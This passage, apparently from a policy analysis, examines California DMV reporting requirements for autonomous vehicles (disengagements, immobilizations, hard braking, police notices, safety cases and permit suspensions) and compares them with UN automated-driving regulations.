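In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still planned to keep disengagements as a measure, proposing that companies applying to test without a driver report every disengagement from the past year, with its causes and remedies. Companies objected, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which summarises and answers the comments. The truck developer Kodiak argued that disengagements are not reliable indicators of safety. Aurora, another truck developer, warned that broad definitions would lead to inconsistent reports and public misunderstanding. The DMV agreed and dropped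 the measure.

The companies' argument was sound, although they had an interest in reporting less. If a public score gets worse whenever a careful test driver takes control, companies have a reason to discourage drivers from being careful. Disengagement counts can still help a company compare two versions of its software, if the roads and the instructions to drivers stay the same.

### Who reports what

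The reports depend on the company's permit. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives this schedule:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within 5 days, with updates and monthly reports | Same | Same |
| System failures | Monthly | – | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a person as fallback |
| Immobilizations | – | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that handle their own fallback |
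| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Police notices of violations | Within 24 or 72 hours | Same | Same |

Deployment means operation outside testing, such as a commercial robotaxi service. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Quarterly reports are due on the last day of each quarter, so a company reporting on the current quarter has almost no time to include a car that gets stuck that evening.

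### System failures

When a test driver takes over because of a system failure, the company must report it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules, defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and includes degraded performance. The company must report the takeover whatever a simulation predicts would have happened without it, so companies can no longer improve their figures by using simulations to exclude takeovers. The report must also give the time, the place and a cause, such as software, weather, construction or the actions of other road users.

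Companies still have to decide why the driver took over, and they can interpret "malfunction" in different ways. In Tempe, Uber's software ran as its designers intended while it repeatedly mispredicted the pedestrian's path. If the operator had braked in time, Uber could have reported the takeover as a response to degraded performance, or called it a precaution and left it out. It is similarly unclear whether Waymo's software malfunctioned when it drove cars past school buses, because it was following its own calculation of how to clear the way.

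The DMV can ask for sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure. This data helps to check the explanation of that failure, but it doesn't reveal takeovers that the company left out of its report. An outside reviewer could estimate how many are missing by classifying a random sample of all takeovers.

### Cars that get stuck

For cars without a driver, the closest equivalent is a vehicle immobilization. The California DMV defines this as a stop of any duration in an active travel lane when the car can't continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

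This definition would exclude most of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout, because the cars usually drove on by themselves. At most 63 of the 1,593 stops could have counted as immobilizations. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes while waiting for remote advice and then drives away doesn't meet the definition.

Under California's definition, a car that needs only a command from a remote assistant isn't immobilized. But the California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) lists such a command as one of the ways an immobilized car might leave the lane. Two companies could therefore read the rules differently and report very different numbers for the same behaviour.

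For each immobilization, the company reports the time, the coordinates, the speed limit, what it tried first, how the car was finally moved, and how many minutes passed until a person drove the car. If the car is towed, nobody drives it, so it is unclear when to stop counting. The time until the lane is clear would be a better measure in every case.

The form also has codes for cars that block an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfere with an emergency scene, or stop on rail tracks. Aurora objected that "blocking" an emergency vehicle is subjective, but the DMV kept the term. Recording how long the emergency vehicle had to wait would answer much of the objection.

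Another code covers several cars from one company that get stuck at the same time within 50 metres of each other. It would not cover a fleet whose cars each block a different intersection, but anyone can identify that failure from the times and durations. If one car is stuck from 5:00 to 5:40 pm, a second from 5:20 to 5:50 and a third from 5:35 to 5:45, all three are stuck between 5:35 and 5:40. Anyone with the full reports could calculate the largest number of cars stuck at once across a whole city. This won't work for privately owned cars, because their manufacturers don't have to report times or places.

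These reports also omit any car that pulls out of traffic before it stops, even if pulling over was the wrong response. Smith's criticism of the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition applies to California's too, which doesn't say where a car may stop or for how long.

### Hard braking

Test cars must report an automated braking event if it meets all of these conditions:

- The speed limit is at least 35 miles an hour.
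- The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
- It loses at least 3 m/s of speed.

Braking at 5.5 m/s² for exactly half a second reduces speed by only 2.75 m/s, so it wouldn't count. Another twentieth of a second would bring the reduction over the threshold.

The company also reports what kind of object the software was braking for, including "no recognized object", how far away it was and how quickly the car was closing on it. These figures help to separate necessary braking from false alarms. To avoid an object that keeps a constant speed, a car that is closing at v metres a second from d metres away must brake at:

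v²/2d

At 10 m/s and 30 metres, the car needs to brake at 1.7 m/s². If it brakes at 6 m/s², it is probably overreacting, unless the object is slowing down as well. At 8 metres it would need 6.3 m/s², and it is more useful to ask why it didn't brake earlier.

The California DMV narrowed the reporting threshold during the rulemaking because it didn't want harmless manoeuvres to mislead the public. It limited the reports to faster roads, where it said unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. It also dropped a requirement to explain the cause of each event in permit applications, after companies complained about the manual work. Limiting reports to faster roads is reasonable for measuring the risk of rear-end crashes, but it leaves out most braking on city streets such as the one where the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, which had a 25 mph limit.

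A count of hard braking also covers only half of what the Tempe crash showed should be measured, because it leaves out late and missing braking. Uber would have had no hard braking to report from that crash. The threshold could even give a company a reason to keep its braking just under 5 m/s². From 35 miles an hour, a car needs about 25 metres to stop at that rate, compared with 17.5 metres at 7 m/s².

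A company stops filing the regular braking reports once it has a deployment permit. The DMV would then have to make a special request for data to find out, for example, whether Waymo's June 2026 update caused false braking on open freeways.

### Miles and police notices

The mileage reports give the total miles for each car, which are needed to calculate a rate, but don't break them down by type of road. Suppose two companies drive 100,000 miles each and report 20 hard-braking events each. One drove 80,000 of its miles on roads where such events count, and the other drove only 20,000. On those roads, the first company had one event every 4,000 miles and the second had one every 1,000, but their published rates would be identical.

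Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a company a notice of noncompliance when they see one of its automated vehicles break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. Companies successfully argued that the deadline should run from when they receive the notice, since police may send it by post.

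These notices should give the DMV a more complete record of violations than scattered citations do. They still depend on an officer being there, so a company's count will rise if the police pay more attention to its cars. They also don't include how many times a car met a school bus or a closed lane, so the problem with Waymo's violation rates remains. The DMV can request information about particular incidents, but the rules don't require a regular count of these encounters.

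### The safety case

California also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Companies applying for a permit must submit a comprehensive description of their safety case, including how they test their software, manage risks, respond to incidents and support their cars remotely.

For remote support, the company must report the average and maximum latency between the car and the remote assistant, and explain how it tested the system's robustness at those latencies. Requiring the maximum is a good idea, but the rules don't specify how long a company must measure, so different companies' maximums may not be comparable.

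Latency also excludes the wait for a free assistant, which was the problem in the blackout. Companies must include response times in the description, but the rules don't require them to report the maximum or to test under overload. The draft would also have required companies to report the number, location and response times of staff who support stopped cars. The California DMV removed this requirement after companies said that the figures change with operational needs. The figures do change, but that is also a reason to report them regularly.

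Some emergency rules set time limits. Companies must certify that staff answer the emergency hotline within 30 seconds. They must also tell their fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request. This limit covers only sending the instruction, so the last car may leave well after the two minutes are up. The schedule of regular reports includes neither time, so the DMV may learn of a 53-minute call only if somebody complains.

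The California DMV wrote in its reasons for the draft that this approach "preserves the self-certification model". The company makes the case for its own system, and the DMV reviews that case and can bring in outside experts. Companies can redact confidential business information from the public version, so other researchers may not be able to check the case.

Companies also need a minimum number of test miles. They must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles before testing them without a driver, and up to 400,000 of these miles can come from other states. The trucking company Knight-Swift thought this was too little to compare automated trucks with human drivers, and Kodiak called the thresholds arbitrary. Both have a point, because even after 500,000 miles without a serious crash, the true rate could still be one every 167,000 miles. That distance can reveal frequent problems, but it can't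 establish that serious crashes are rare. The DMV says it treats mileage as only one indicator among several.

### Imminent hazards and partial bans

The DMV can restrict a fleet without taking all of it off the road. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit where, when or in what weather they drive, or require a person on board. In November, for example, it banned Waymo from state freeways.

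The DMV normally gives a company 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, defined as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" of causing severe injury, or making a severe injury worse, if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish. The second part of that definition would cover a car that drags someone it has already hit.

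Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a company has five days after an immediate restriction to demand a hearing, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem, though the rules don't specify how much data is enough.

The rules also don't specify how many violations make a hazard imminent. Two members of the public proposed requiring a public hearing, with possible suspension, after more than three accidents. The DMV rejected this limit as too rigid, with good reason, because a fixed count ignores how far a fleet drives. A fleet that crashes once every million miles would have ten crashes in 10 million miles and exceed the limit. A fleet with 20 times that crash rate would have only two crashes in 100,000 miles and stay under it. A limit on the crash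 rate would be fairer, but a small fleet might injure several people before regulators could estimate its rate with any confidence.

The DMV may also immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving software, which could discourage companies from disclosing defects. A company that reports a defect before it has a remedy risks losing part of its service, and Waymo took that risk when it filed its November recall for closed lanes. Federal law limits how far a company can avoid this risk, but the DMV could encourage early disclosure by treating it more leniently than concealment.

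### The United Nations' approach

The UN regulations on automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, rely more on the manufacturer's argument for safety. They combine a safety management system, a safety case, testing, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The management system is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, and the safety case applies to a particular vehicle. Testing checks parts of that case before the vehicle goes into use, and monitoring is meant to find problems that the tests missed.

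The rules set few fixed pass marks. This makes sense because they may apply to a slow campus shuttle as well as a car on a motorway, and a stop that is safe for one could be deadly for the other. A fixed mark can also reward the wrong behaviour. If a rule required a car to come to rest within ten seconds of a collision, the Cruise car would have passed, since it made its final stop after 8.8 seconds with a woman underneath it.

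A safety case would not necessarily have prevented that crash either. Cruise's engineers could reasonably have argued that pulling over after a side impact protects people from other traffic, but this argument would have assumed that the software could correctly recognise a side impact and notice anyone trapped under the car. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer find such assumptions and ask for a test of each one. If the reviewer overlooks them too, the document may make everyone more confident without making the system safer.

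### Counts against arguments

Counts are easier to compare and harder to explain away. If every company uses the same threshold for hard braking, outsiders can see which fleet brakes hard most often without relying on its managers' view of their own safety. But counts must be adjusted for the right measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and a company that knows the threshold can change its cars or how it classifies events to stay below it.

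Safety cases avoid some of this because they can cover the actual system, including hazards that nobody has counted yet. But they are very hard to compare, because one company may rely on simulation and another on track tests, and the two have no common scale. A company also chooses which risks to discuss and writes the argument after it has invested in the design.

Truck makers in California preferred the second approach. Daimler Truck wanted safety cases, federal crash reports and police notices to replace the monthly reports on disengagements and braking. Aurora asked for fewer, more objective measures, with figures on human drivers for comparison. That comparison would be useful. But Daimler's proposal would leave regulators waiting for crashes and citations, which may take years to reveal a problem in a small test fleet.

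The two approaches work better together if the safety case contains predictions that can be checked against the counts. The California DMV intends to do something like this by comparing test data with the claims in each company's case. Suppose a company claims that its cars get stuck in traffic no more than once every 100,000 miles on average, or ten times in a million miles. If that claim is true and the events are independent, a total of 20 or more would occur at most about once in 300 such million-mile periods. If the company did report 20, the DMV could ask which part of the safety case was wrong.

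Immobilizations often share a cause, as the blackout showed, so the company should also predict how many cars one event could stop at once. The rules don't require either prediction. Without these predictions, a company can describe almost any number of stuck cars as consistent with its safety case.
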